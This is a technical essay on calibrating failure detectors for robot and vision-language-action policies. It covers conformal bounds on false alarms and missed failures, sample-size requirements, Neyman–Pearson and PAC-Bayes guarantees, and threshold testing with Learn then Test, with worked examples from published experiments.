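| Task | Rollouts in familiar scenes | Successes | Rollouts in changed scenes | Successes |
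|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 100 | 89% | 300 | 57% |
| Stacking blocks | 200 | 60% | 600 | 36% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 150 | 40% | 150 | 29% |

A detector that raised an alarm in every changed scene and no others would flag about 77% of the failures in these rollouts, but also about 62% of the successes. It would miss all roughly 180 failures in familiar scenes.

Real scores can do better, because a rollout that starts in a familiar scene may look stranger as it goes wrong. On average, both of FIPER's scores were higher for failures in familiar scenes than for successes in changed ones, as a good detector requires. But a large gap between averages doesn't guarantee few false alarms. Römer and colleagues also tested a score that measures the distance from clusters of familiar observations, and it raised false alarms in 76% of successes even though its averages for successes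 and failures were far apart.

Lee and Har also tested whether failures in familiar scenes can be detected. Their own score measures how much a VLA's actions disagree after small random changes to its weights. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is chance. With the familiar green cup, their score reached 0.75 on 10 failures and 20 successes. In familiar simulated scenes it reached 0.89 for one VLA and 0.96 for another, although both policies succeeded in about 95% of attempts. All three figures are somewhat optimistic, since each is the best result from several perturbation strengths. Still, they suggest that failures in familiar scenes are often detectable, at least by a score that does not measure novelty directly.

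Lee and Har also ran a VLA on 12 sets of simulated tasks with changed positions, surroundings or objects, using 500 rollouts per set. The four sets with changed objects are a good test of whether novelty means failure, because the policy still succeeded in most attempts. The table gives the AUROC of three scores on these sets.

| Task set with changed objects | Policy success rate | FIPER's observation score | Distance from familiar clusters | Disagreement after weight changes |
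|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 97.8% | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Object handling | 93.6% | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Task goals | 84.8% | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Long tasks | 66.6% | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.88 |

The two novelty scores worked well on the first set, though it contained only 11 failures. On the long tasks, the cluster distance was usually higher for successes than for failures. Changing the object makes both successes and failures look new, so novelty may no longer distinguish between them.

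In object-handling tasks with changed surroundings, the policy succeeded in 76% of attempts, but both novelty scores had a balanced accuracy of only 51%. When they caught a failure, the alarm came on average less than 4% of the way through the rollout. One would expect these numbers if the new surroundings triggered an alarm almost immediately in nearly every rollout.

The disagreement score also performed poorly when the objects in these tasks were in new positions. Its AUROC was 0.64, the highest of the five scores tested, and three of the others were below 0.5.

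### Training the score on failures

A laboratory with some labelled failures can use them to train the score, as *ReAP* does. This may separate successes from failures much better, but if the threshold is set using successes alone, the guarantee still covers only false alarms. After training, the score is a fixed function, and ranking the calibration successes by it does not bound the share of future failures that score below the threshold.

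The training failures cannot bound the rate of missed failures by themselves, because training fits the score to them. In an extreme case, a network memorises 50 training failures, gives each of them a score near 1, and gives every other rollout a small random score. A threshold calibrated on new successes for 5% false alarms then lies near the top of the random scores. The false-alarm guarantee holds, but the detector catches only about 5% of new failures, despite catching all 50 training failures.

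Tuning a score on failures raises the same problem in a milder form. Lee and Har used the ten green-cup failures to choose among five perturbation strengths, then set the threshold using separate successes. They state that the guarantee applies only to successful rollouts under familiar conditions. To bound the miss rate as well, a laboratory has to keep some failures out of both training and tuning, or prove how well the trained score generalises to new failures.

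### What can be learned from one class

Learning theorists study a closely related problem called out-of-distribution detection, in which an algorithm learns only from ordinary inputs and must then recognise inputs of other kinds. If all the ordinary inputs belong to a single class, the problem is called one-class novelty detection. Training a detector only on successes is a problem of this kind.

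Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that if a family contains at least two different alarm rules, no algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best one for all pairs of distributions as the number of ordinary examples grows. Getting close to the best rule is already a more modest goal than keeping misses below a fixed limit, because the best rule may itself be poor.

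The proof depends on the failure prevalence p, which the algorithm cannot determine because it receives no failures. The rule it learns must therefore be nearly optimal for every value of p. The same rule must have nearly the lowest false-alarm rate in the family, in case p is close to 0, and nearly the lowest miss rate, in case p is close to 1. Suppose the family includes a rule that always raises an alarm and one that never does. The lowest possible miss rate and false-alarm rate are then both zero, but no single rule can achieve both if successes and failures overlap. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, so the difficulty lies in learning how to rank the records as well as in choosing the threshold.

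Fang and colleagues show, however, that one-class learning is possible if successes and failures never produce the same record, the number of possible records is finite, and the family includes practically every rule. The algorithm can then raise an alarm at any record that did not occur among the successes. It misses no failures, and its false-alarm rate approaches zero as the observed successes come to cover almost every record a success can produce. This cannot work in practice for camera images. A single colour image of 96 by 96 pixels, the size used in two of the simulated tasks of Römer and colleagues, has about 10⁶⁶⁶⁰⁰ possible values, so almost every new success would trigger an alarm.

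When infinitely many records are possible, successful rollouts alone cannot bound missed failures, even if successes and failures are fully separated. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that this holds even when the number of examples required may depend on the unknown distribution. For example, suppose a robot grips a 100-millimetre handle at a random point, and every grip holds except within a 0.02-millimetre stretch around a hidden crack. The grip's position determines the outcome, so the total variation distance between successes and failures is 1. But after 100 successful grips, there are gaps of about a millimetre between neighbouring positions, and nothing indicates which gap contains the crack. A detector limited to 5% false alarms can flag only about 5 millimetres of the handle. If the crack is equally likely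 to be anywhere, the detector will miss it about 95% of the time, much as it would if failures and successes looked the same.

Stronger assumptions make learning possible. Garov and Chaudhuri first assume that every possible failure lies more than a known distance τ from every possible success. A detector that raises an alarm only when it is more than τ from every recorded success then misses no failures, and its false alarms become rarer as recorded successes fill the space. If the successes also lie within a region of known maximum size, a fixed number of them is enough for any distribution that meets these conditions. Learning is also possible if successes and failures do not overlap and there is a known limit on how abruptly the probability density of failures can change. This limit rules out a narrow concentration of failures like the one around the crack.

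Even if τ is known, the number of successes needed can be enormous. On a line of length 20τ, ten well-placed successes cover every position. The T-block policy of Römer and colleagues has 64 image features, and covering a ball of the same diameter in 64 dimensions takes at least 10⁶⁴ successes. Real observations probably occupy only a small part of such a space, so a much smaller number may be enough in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data have such favourable properties. But τ describes how far failures are from successes, so a laboratory cannot check its value by recording more successes.

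## Bounding missed failures with failed rollouts

With labelled failures, a laboratory can bound the miss rate by the same rank argument, applied to the other end of the ordering. It sorts the peak scores of n failed rollouts that it kept out of training. To miss a new failure with probability at most ε, it sets the threshold at the k-th lowest peak, with

k = ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋.

The detector misses a new failure only if its peak score lies below this threshold, which puts it among the k lowest of all n + 1 peaks. The probability of this is at most k/(n + 1), which is at or below ε because k was rounded down. With 50 failures and ε = 5%, k is 2, so the threshold is the second-lowest peak and the detector misses a new failure with probability 2/51, about 3.9%. If the score can take only a few values, a score equal to the threshold has to trigger an alarm for this bound to hold, whereas the false-alarm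 bound requires that it not trigger one.

Since k must be at least 1, the laboratory needs ε(n + 1) ≥ 1, or

n ≥ 1/ε − 1.

A 5% bound on missed failures therefore requires at least 19 failures, and a 1% bound at least 99. With fewer, the threshold has to be so low that the detector always raises an alarm. Bounding false alarms at the same rates requires the same minimum numbers of successes. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), which presents a monitor that keeps learning after deployment, five real calibration runs were too few to set a threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate.

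Randomising can help a little. With 9 failures and a target of 5%, the laboratory can use the lowest peak as its threshold in a random half of all rollouts and raise an alarm regardless in the other half. The detector then misses 10% of failures in one half and none in the other, or 5% overall, but at least half of all successes trigger a false alarm. Luo and colleagues prove that no rule based only on the order of the scores can do better. With n failures and a target of ε, such a rule has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (n + 1)ε. This bound reaches zero exactly at the minimum sample size.

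The miss bound is also marginal, so the realised miss rate varies between calibration sets, as the realised false-alarm rate does. In Farid and colleagues' experiments with conformal prediction, the average miss rate met the target, but many individual detectors exceeded it. A high-confidence guarantee requires more failed rollouts. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) chooses no threshold if none passes its stricter test.

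### Driver warnings and robot grasps

Luo and colleagues first posted their method in 2021, before most detectors calibrated on successes appeared. The method sets the threshold from unsafe cases alone, and they tested it on recorded traffic and simulated grasps.

Their algorithm as printed rounds ε(n + 1) up instead of down, so it guarantees a miss rate of at most ε + 1/(n + 1), not ε. With 50 unsafe cases and ε = 5%, the miss probability is 3/51, or 5.9%. Luo and colleagues state the extra term and tell users to subtract it from the target first. They also recommend about 30 unsafe cases for a 5% bound, somewhat more than the minimum of 19. With 30 cases the threshold is still the lowest peak, which tends to be lower than the lowest of 19. The extra cases therefore make the realised miss rate lower and less variable, but by themselves they do not reduce false alarms. The threshold can move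 up to the second-lowest peak only with at least 39 cases.

For the driver warnings, the forecasting model Trajectron++ predicted how surrounding traffic would move. The failure score rose as the predicted distance to the nearest road user fell, with a car straight ahead counting as closer than one equally far to the side. A case counted as unsafe if the true distance later fell below a set limit, even if no one crashed. The researchers drew one trajectory from each recorded scene to keep the cases exchangeable, and averaged results over 100 random splits into calibration and test data.

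The experiments used two public datasets: nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, and a larger collection by the company Lyft. Miss rates came within one or two percentage points of the target. On nuScenes, the false alarm rate was generally well below 1%, but "unsafe" was a loose label there. The calibration split had only 105 scenes and contained 50 to 70 unsafe cases, so roughly half or more of the scenes must have counted as unsafe. The Lyft calibration data had about 50 unsafe cases in some 2,400 scenes, or around 2%, which is closer to the failure rate of a good robot policy.

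Luo and colleagues also measured how much the miss rate on the Lyft data varied between splits. At a target of 6%, the variance was 0.0014, which is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, more than half the target. At a target of 2%, the standard deviation was 3.1 points. They concluded from the small variances that the rates stayed close to the target, but a company that calibrates once can end up well above it. The spread doesn't suggest that misses come in clusters, since the miss rate would vary at least as much if the cases were independent, with about 50 unsafe cases for calibration and as many for testing.

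The grasping test used synthetic objects and a gripper with two parallel jaws. Before each attempt, a neural network received a 3D scan of the object and the proposed grasp, and estimated the probability that the robot would pick up and move the object. A low probability triggered an alarm. Luo and colleagues do not give the number of failed grasps in the calibration set.

| Target miss rate | Measured miss rate | False-alarm rate |
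|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 10% | 4% |

Doubling the allowed miss rate cut false alarms by almost two thirds. With random numbers in place of the network's estimate, the miss rate stayed within its bound, but 90% to 95% of good grasps triggered an alarm.

### An unsafe region learned from human flags

A laboratory that trains its score on failures normally has to calibrate it on separate failures. Feldman and colleagues found a type of score that can be trained and calibrated on the same failures.

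A person watches rollouts and stops any that becomes unsafe. The method stores the final state of each stopped rollout. A state can be the robot's position and velocity, for instance, or a compressed camera image. During use, the detector raises an alarm whenever the current state is within a distance r of any stored state.

To set the radius r, the laboratory computes the distance from each of the N stored states to its nearest neighbour among the others, sorts these distances and takes the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉. Suppose a drone has crashed at 0, 1, 3 and 7 metres along a corridor. The distances to the nearest other crash are 1, 1, 2 and 4 metres. For a miss rate of at most 40%, k is 3, so the detector raises an alarm within 2 metres of any earlier crash.

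To see why this works without separate calibration data, suppose the next unsafe state is added to the N stored ones. Each of the N + 1 states then has a distance to its nearest neighbour among the rest. Because the states are exchangeable, the new state's distance is equally likely to have any rank, so with probability at least 1 − ε it is no larger than the k-th smallest of the other N distances. Ties can only raise this probability. The laboratory has to compute r before it sees the new state, but leaving that state out can only increase the other distances, because it might have been the nearest neighbour of some stored states. The computed radius is therefore at least as large as the argument requires, and the miss rate is at most ε. Feldman and colleagues also prove that the miss rate is at least ε − 2/(N + 1) if no two pairs of states are equally far apart, so the upper bound is close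 to tight when N is large.

Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most ε still takes at least 1/ε − 1 failures, but none of them has to be held back from training. With 25 failures, a laboratory that trains on 15 and calibrates on 10 cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1/11, about 9%. The nearest-neighbour rule uses all 25 for both and can guarantee 1/26, about 4%.

The guarantee for a single state carries over to the whole rollout. An unsafe rollout ends, by definition, in an unsafe state, and the probability that the alarm misses that state is at most ε, so the probability that it misses the whole rollout is also at most ε. Because the guarantee covers only the last state, the alarm may not come until the person would have stopped the robot. To get earlier alarms, the person can stop rollouts as soon as trouble seems imminent, or the laboratory can store the state from several steps earlier.

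Feldman and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated quadcopter whose planning software had no information about the obstacles in the room. It crashed in 52% of its flights, and the method used 25 crashes as its stored failures. Over 20 repetitions, the share of all flights that crashed without an alarm stayed within the bound, which is ε times the failure prevalence. Subtracting the distance to the nearest safe state from the distance to the nearest unsafe one reduced false alarms and kept the guarantee. A score based only on distance from safe states also kept the guarantee but raised many more false alarms, because new flights often started far from any recorded safe state. They also tried standard classifiers, calibrated on 10 of the 25 crashes. Only a random forest that weighted the two classes equally did about as well as the nearest-neighbour rule.

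In another test, a learned policy steered a simulated quadcopter through a gate using camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 flights and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss the gate. The detector used 30 of the stopped flights and 100 safe ones, and the rest served as test data. Feldman and colleagues tried four ways of compressing the images, and the average miss rate stayed below ε with each. The simplest methods, which used principal component analysis, gave the fewest false alarms. The bound covers flights that this researcher would have stopped, which may not be quite the same as flights that would have missed the gate.

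### Warnings with a lead time

A detector can meet a bound on the miss rate even if its alarms are useless. Suppose every failed attempt at the peg task times out at step 400, and every success finishes sooner. A timer that raises an alarm at step 400 then misses no failures and raises no false alarms, but its alarms come too late for anyone to act on them.

*Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents* (Katz, Braimah and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that wraps an existing policy without changing it and lets the user choose how far ahead of a failure the warning must come. The rate of "unpreempted" failures provably stays below any limit the user sets, provided that the calibration and test episodes are exchangeable.

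That rate could be a share of all rollouts or a share of failed rollouts, which would in effect be a miss rate with a deadline. A user has to know which before choosing a limit. If a policy fails 2% of the time, a 5% limit on the share of all rollouts would be no constraint, because even a detector that never raised an alarm would meet it.

The rank argument gives both bounds. To bound the share of failed rollouts that lack a warning at least L steps before the failure, a laboratory records the highest score in each calibration failure up to the point L steps before it fails, and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest of these scores instead of the k-th lowest peak. To bound the share of all rollouts that fail without such a warning at η, it ranks all N calibration rollouts together and uses k = ⌊η(N + 1)⌋, counting each success as infinitely high because it cannot be an unwarned failure.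 In both cases, a longer lead time tends to lower the threshold and cause more false alarms, because the detector has less of the rollout to use.

Katz and colleagues therefore train the score to keep false alarms low. Their method came close to the lowest possible false-alarm rate in simulated systems with few enough states to calculate that rate. They also tested it on a simulated humanoid robot and on a quadcopter avoiding obstacles, where the calculation is impractical. When the test episodes were not exchangeable with the calibration episodes, the rate of unpreempted failures got worse, though they describe the decline as relatively graceful. This result covers only the changes they tried, and the theorem does not limit the rate under other changes.

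### The price of nineteen failures

A laboratory that runs its policy and waits for failures needs n/p rollouts on average to collect n of them, where p is the failure prevalence. At a prevalence of 2%, collecting 19 failures takes about 950 rollouts on average, and roughly one laboratory in ten would need more than 1,230. Collecting 19 successes from the same policy takes about 20 rollouts.

| Failure prevalence | Average rollouts for a 5% miss bound | Average rollouts for a 1% miss bound |
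|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95 | 495 |
| 10% | 190 | 990 |
| 2% | 950 | 4,950 |
| 0.5% | 3,800 | 19,800 |

If each rollout takes two minutes, including time to reset the scene, 950 rollouts take about 32 hours of robot time and 3,800 take about 127. Halving the failure prevalence doubles these times. Retraining the policy may also change how it fails, and the laboratory would then have to start collecting again. Feldman and colleagues could collect failures with few flights because their policies were poor. At a crash rate of 52%, 25 crashes take about 48 flights.

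A better policy makes the bound more expensive only if the target for the miss rate stays the same. Suppose an operator wants at most a share η of all rollouts to fail without an alarm. Feldman and colleagues suggest choosing ε = η/p for this purpose. The number of failures required is then p/η − 1, and the average number of rollouts is

(p/η − 1)/p = 1/η − 1/p.

For η = 0.1%, a policy that fails 2% of the time needs a 5% miss bound and 950 rollouts. A policy that fails 1% of the time needs only a 10% miss bound, which takes 9 failures and 900 rollouts. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a 50% miss bound is enough, which takes one failure and 500 rollouts on average. The required number of rollouts falls as the policy improves, but so does the guaranteed detection rate. However rarely failures occur, a detector that may miss half of them offers little protection to someone standing next to the arm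 when it drops something.

The calculation also requires knowing p, the prevalence of failures. After 19 failures in 950 rollouts, a 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. Feldman and colleagues mention the option of using a more cautious estimate of p. At 3.1%, the operator would need a miss bound of about 3.2%, and so 30 failures instead of 19.

The miss bound does not depend on how many successes the calibration data contain. Luo and colleagues tested this by deleting safe cases, and their warning system performed about as well as before. A laboratory can therefore collect failures from a large archive of past rollouts and ignore the successes, as long as it does not favour some kinds of failure over others. Provoking failures is riskier, because they may differ from those the policy produces on its own.

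### Varied failures and rare ones

Nobody can list every way a robot can fail, but the bound needs only a representative sample of failures. The 19 calibration failures in the peg task could all have different causes, and the next failure could have a cause that nobody has seen before. The new peak is still equally likely to have any rank, as long as all 20 failures come from the same policy attempting the same task under the same conditions.

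The bound applies to the mixture of failures as a whole, however, and a rare type contributes little to it. If type j makes up a share wⱼ of all failures and the detector misses a share βⱼ of that type, the overall miss rate is

β = w₁β₁ + w₂β₂ + …

An overall bound of ε therefore implies only that βⱼ ≤ ε/wⱼ. With ε = 5%, the detector can miss at most 10% of a type that makes up half of all failures, and at most 25% of one that makes up a fifth. It can miss every failure of a type that makes up 4%. If that type is the arm hitting a person's hand and all other failures are dropped pegs, the 5% bound gives no protection against the more serious failure.

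With few calibration failures, the threshold can also depend on whether they happen to include a rare type. Suppose that 4% of failures have lower peak scores than nearly all successes. A set of 19 failures contains none of them with probability 0.96¹⁹, or 46%, and the threshold is then usually too high to catch this type. In the other 54% of sets, one of these failures has the lowest peak and so sets the threshold, and nearly every success triggers a false alarm. With 99 failures, the threshold for a 5% bound is the fifth-lowest peak, so the set can contain up to four failures of this type without any of them setting the threshold. The false-alarm rate is then often much lower, but only because the detector no longer catches the rare type.

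The mixture of failure types can also change between calibration and use. If the detector always misses one type, that type adds 4 percentage points to the miss rate when it makes up 4% of failures, and 30 points when it makes up 30%. Feldman and colleagues tested such a change on their obstacle course by varying how often flights started in each half of the room, which determined which pillars the quadcopter hit. They calibrated for a miss rate of 5% with 25 crashes. When all the calibration flights started in the same half, the miss rate rose sharply as more test flights started in the other half. When 25% or 50% of the calibration flights started in that other half, the miss rate stayed near 5% for every mixture tested. A modest number of examples of each type was enough here, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this for every score.

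To guarantee a miss rate for each type of failure, a laboratory can use Mondrian conformal prediction, which sorts the calibration failures by type and computes a threshold from each group. Because the type of a coming failure isn't known in advance, the detector has to use the lowest threshold for every rollout. The miss rate is then at most ε for every type, and the false-alarm rate is set by the type that is hardest to detect. Feldman and colleagues propose something similar for two people who disagree about what is unsafe. Their method learns a separate region from each person's flags and raises an alarm in either region.

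Each type then needs its own 19 failures for a 5% bound, so the rarest type determines how many rollouts are needed. At a failure prevalence of 2%, a type that makes up 4% of failures occurs in 0.08% of rollouts, so collecting 19 examples takes 23,750 rollouts on average. The laboratory also has to choose the types before looking at the scores, and a person has to assign every failure to one of them. This requires a list of failure types again, and a type missing from the list is covered only by the bound for the group it is assigned to.

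Separate calibration is easier to use when the detector can tell which group a rollout belongs to while it is running. Luo and colleagues suggest a driver warning system whose guarantee holds whether or not it is raining. Such a system could use one threshold for rain and another for dry weather, instead of applying the lower one everywhere. It would still need at least 19 unsafe cases in the rain for a 5% bound.

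## Bounding both errors at once

A laboratory with labelled successes and failures can calculate one threshold from each class. The successes give a threshold η₀, and any threshold at or above η₀ keeps false alarms within the limit α. The failures give a threshold η₁, and any threshold at or below η₁ keeps misses within the limit ε. A single threshold can meet both limits only if η₀ ≤ η₁, which requires nearly all the successes to have lower peak scores than nearly all the failures.

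With 19 rollouts of each class and two 5% limits, η₀ is the highest peak among the successes and η₁ is the lowest among the failures, so both limits can be met only if the two groups don't overlap. With larger calibration sets, a few rollouts can fall on the wrong side of the threshold, but more data doesn't help if the score separates the classes poorly. The crude peg detector, which distinguishes only smooth motion, jerky motion and slips, can catch at most about 46% of failures at a 5% false-alarm rate, so no threshold gives it 5% false alarms and 30% misses, however many rollouts the laboratory labels.

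A procedure that always returned a threshold would violate one of its two guarantees for this detector. A sound procedure must therefore be able to abstain, which means returning no threshold. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) includes this option in its general method for setting thresholds, because no method can achieve every error limit for every distribution. Abstention happens once, at calibration, and is separate from a detector raising no alarm during a rollout. After an abstention, the laboratory can relax its limits, improve the score or label more rollouts.

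Abstention also weakens marginal guarantees. The 5% bound on false alarms is an average over all calibration sets, but the laboratory uses its threshold only when η₀ ≤ η₁. This tends to happen when the calibration successes have unusually low scores, which make η₀ too low. If the procedure abstains half the time, the average false alarm rate over the sets that yield a threshold could be as high as 10%.

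When η₁ is below η₀, the laboratory can still use both thresholds. The robot could slow down when the score crosses η₁ and stop when it crosses η₀. On average, the robot would then fail without first slowing down in at most a share ε of failures, and would stop in at most a share α of successes. It might also slow down in many successes, and neither bound limits how many.

### Confidence in one particular threshold

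Neyman–Pearson classification keeps one type of error below a fixed limit and makes the other as small as possible. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) gives a rule that does this for any score and guarantees with high confidence that the limit holds. The rule requires the examples from the class whose error is limited to be independent draws from one distribution.

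To limit false alarms, the laboratory sorts the peaks of n held-out successes and sets the threshold at the k-th smallest. As with the highest of 19 peaks, the realised false-alarm rate is above α only if at least k of the n peaks lie below the level that a share α of all successes exceed. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so for continuous scores

P(realised rate > α) = Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ,

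where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j rollouts from n. The rule takes the smallest k for which this probability is at most δ. That gives the lowest permitted threshold, and so the fewest misses.

The highest possible threshold is the largest peak (k = n), for which the sum is (1 − α)ⁿ. A 5% limit with 95% confidence requires 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so the laboratory again needs at least 59 successes. To use the second-highest peak instead, it needs at least 93. Limiting misses to the same level with the same confidence requires the same numbers of failures.

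The table gives the minimum number of held-out rollouts needed from the relevant class. The last column is for the confidence level required for each individual test in VLA-TuG, a recent detector.

| Error limit | Average guarantee | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99.75% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 22 | 29 | 57 |
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 59 | 117 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 299 | 597 |

Tong and colleagues swap two of these numbers, giving 45 for a 10% limit with 95% confidence and 29 for a 5% limit with 90% confidence. Their formula gives the values in the table. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still uses the rule, with a default limit of 10% and 90% confidence, for which 22 examples are enough.

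The extra confidence requires many more rollouts when failures are rare. If 2% of rollouts fail, collecting 59 failures takes 2,950 rollouts on average, compared with 950 for the average guarantee.

Tong and colleagues simulated the effect of omitting this margin. They drew 1,000 data sets of 1,000 scores each, about half from each class, with normally distributed scores in both classes. For each data set, they chose the lowest threshold that kept the observed error of one class at or below 5%. The true error was above 5% in about half of the data sets. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better. With the Neyman–Pearson rule, the true error stayed below 5% in at least 95% of the data sets.

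They also applied the rule to forecasts of state-led mass killings, which are rare, like the failures of a good robot policy. Only 60 of the 6,365 observations preceded a killing. For a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees), they suggest that limiting missed killings to 20%, with 90% confidence, might be reasonable if users accept false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases.

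The rule extends to both errors. If a laboratory calculates η₀ from its successes and η₁ from its failures, each with 95% confidence, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most 10%. Raising the threshold never increases false alarms or reduces misses, so if η₀ ≤ η₁, every threshold between them meets both limits with at least 90% confidence. The laboratory may choose any of these thresholds after looking at the data. To limit both error rates to 10%, it needs at least 29 successes and 29 failures, and at that minimum the two groups' scores must not overlap.

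The confidence level applies to all calibrations, including those that end in abstention. If at most 10% of calibrations return a threshold that breaks a limit, and only half return a threshold at all, then up to 20% of the returned thresholds may break a limit. In the worst case, no threshold on the score can meet the limits, so every returned threshold breaks at least one. The guarantee then ensures only that the procedure abstains at least 90% of the time.

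### Training and certifying on the same rollouts

The Neyman–Pearson rule requires rollouts that were not used to train the score. Farid and colleagues instead use PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which bounds a detector's error on new rollouts from its error on its training rollouts.

The method works with a probability distribution over neural networks rather than one network. It starts from a prior distribution, fixed without looking at the N rollouts in question, and training on those rollouts turns it into a posterior distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ,

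expected error ≤ training error + √{[KL + ln(2√N/δ)] / (2N)}.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. Memorising the training failures usually requires a large move, so a network that does this has a low training error but a large penalty. Even if the posterior doesn't move, the penalty at 95% confidence is 2 percentage points with 10,000 rollouts and 17 with 100.

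This formula bounds only the overall error, so Farid and colleagues derive a second bound in which the user weights the two classes. Putting all the weight on failures bounds the miss rate, and putting it all on successes bounds the false-alarm rate. The second bound has a larger penalty. For the miss rate, it divides the square root above by a conservative estimate of the failure prevalence and includes another term for the uncertainty of that estimate.

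With 10,000 rollouts, the 2-point penalty becomes at least 8 points at a prevalence of 25%. At a prevalence of 2% it exceeds 100 points, so the bound is useless even though the data contain about 200 failures. In the formula Farid and colleagues print, the number of failures needed grows as failures become rarer, although they remark that a fixed number of examples of the rarer class is enough for a given confidence level. Applying the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound to the failed rollouts alone would remove this dependence on prevalence. With 200 failures, the penalty would then be at least about 13 points.

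If a finished detector misses 20 of 200 held-out failures (10%), a standard binomial calculation puts its true miss rate below about 14% with 95% confidence. Holding failures out gives a much tighter bound but leaves fewer for training the score.

Farid and colleagues tested their method on a drone and a robot arm. The drone used depth images to choose a path around obstacles, and a crash counted as a failure. In the harder setting, the researchers hid extra obstacles behind the visible ones. The detector looked at the four most recent images, and it had to predict a crash 10 images ahead because the drone takes about half a second to stop. The arm had to pick up one of three mugs, and it failed if it didn't lift the mug or pressed on it too hard. The researchers tested three versions of the arm's policy, saved at different points in training, which failed at different rates. For each drone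 setting, they used 10,000 simulated rollouts to train the prior and another 10,000 for the posterior and the bound. For each mug policy, they used 5,000 for each purpose.

| Task | Failure prevalence in simulation | Bound on overall error | Overall error in simulation | Errors on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, ordinary obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
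| Mugs, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Mugs, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Mugs, weakest policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

The bounds are only about 2 to 3 percentage points above the errors measured in simulation, which is impressive for neural networks that process images. But they limit the miss rate only loosely. For the best mug policy, an overall error of 8.7% when 12.4% of runs fail could mean missing 70% of failures. Farid and colleagues also plot separate bounds on misses and false alarms for the drone and the middle mug policy, and the measured rates follow these bounds closely.

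On the real drone, the detectors caught all 11 crashes and raised 3 false alarms in 19 successful flights. Nine of the crashes came from the setting with hidden obstacles, and detecting nine out of nine is consistent with a miss rate of up to 28% at 95% confidence. With the middle mug policy, the real error of 13.3% was slightly above the bound. That figure comes from only 30 attempts, so the true rate could be between about 4% and 31%, and the result neither confirms nor refutes the bound. The theorem also covers only environments like those in training, which were simulated.

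Farid and colleagues object that the usual conformal guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so it does not limit a designer's chance of getting a bad detector. In their method, the designer can make that chance as small as desired by lowering δ.

The objection is valid against marginal guarantees, but it is not a reason to prefer PAC-Bayes bounds. Farid and colleagues write that a version of conformal prediction with high-probability guarantees is computationally intractable except in very simple settings. Setting one threshold on a finished score is such a setting, and the rule of Tong and colleagues requires only one sum of binomial probabilities. The advantage of PAC-Bayes bounds is that the same rollouts can train and certify the detector. This matters most when there are too few failures to split between the two tasks, but the penalty in the bound is also largest then. Farid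 and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with a success rate of 99.9% may require a very large number of rollouts, and their own policies succeeded at most about 88% of the time.

### Testing candidate thresholds

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* presents VLA-TuG, a small recurrent network that computes a failure score at each step from a VLA's internal activations. The paper sets one limit on false alarms and another on failures with no alarm at or before their onset. It uses Learn then Test, the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, to look for a threshold that meets both limits.

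For each candidate threshold, Learn then Test starts from the null hypothesis that the threshold breaks at least one of the limits. It accepts the threshold only if the calibration data would be very unlikely under that hypothesis.

Suppose the false-alarm rate must be at most 20% and the early detection rate at least 35%. A candidate threshold produces 6 false alarms in 80 calibration successes. If its true false-alarm rate were 20%, the number of false alarms would follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 16, and the probability of 6 or fewer would be 0.0018, which is the p-value for false alarms. The same threshold detects 50 of 100 calibration failures early. If its true early detection rate were 35%, the probability of detecting 50 or more early would be 0.0015, which is the p-value for early detection.

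The p-value for the threshold as a whole is the larger of the two, 0.0018. No further correction is necessary because, if the threshold breaks the false-alarm limit, the larger p-value can be small only if the false-alarm p-value is small, which rarely happens. The same holds for the detection limit.

Testing more thresholds raises the risk of accepting a bad one by chance. Learn then Test can limit this risk with fixed-sequence testing. The laboratory orders the thresholds before looking at the calibration data, tests them one by one at level δ and stops at the first one that doesn't pass. To accept any bad threshold, the procedure must first accept the earliest bad one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ, however many thresholds there are.

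This works well if the sequence starts with a threshold that is likely to pass. With two opposing limits, neither end of the range is likely to pass, because very low thresholds cause too many false alarms and very high ones miss too many failures. VLA-TuG therefore starts sequences from 40 points in a grid of 181 thresholds. To keep the total risk at 10%, each sequence has to use a level of 0.1/40 = 0.0025. Among the thresholds that pass, VLA-TuG uses the one with the highest early detection rate on the calibration data. Learn then Test allows this choice because its guarantee covers all thresholds that pass at once.

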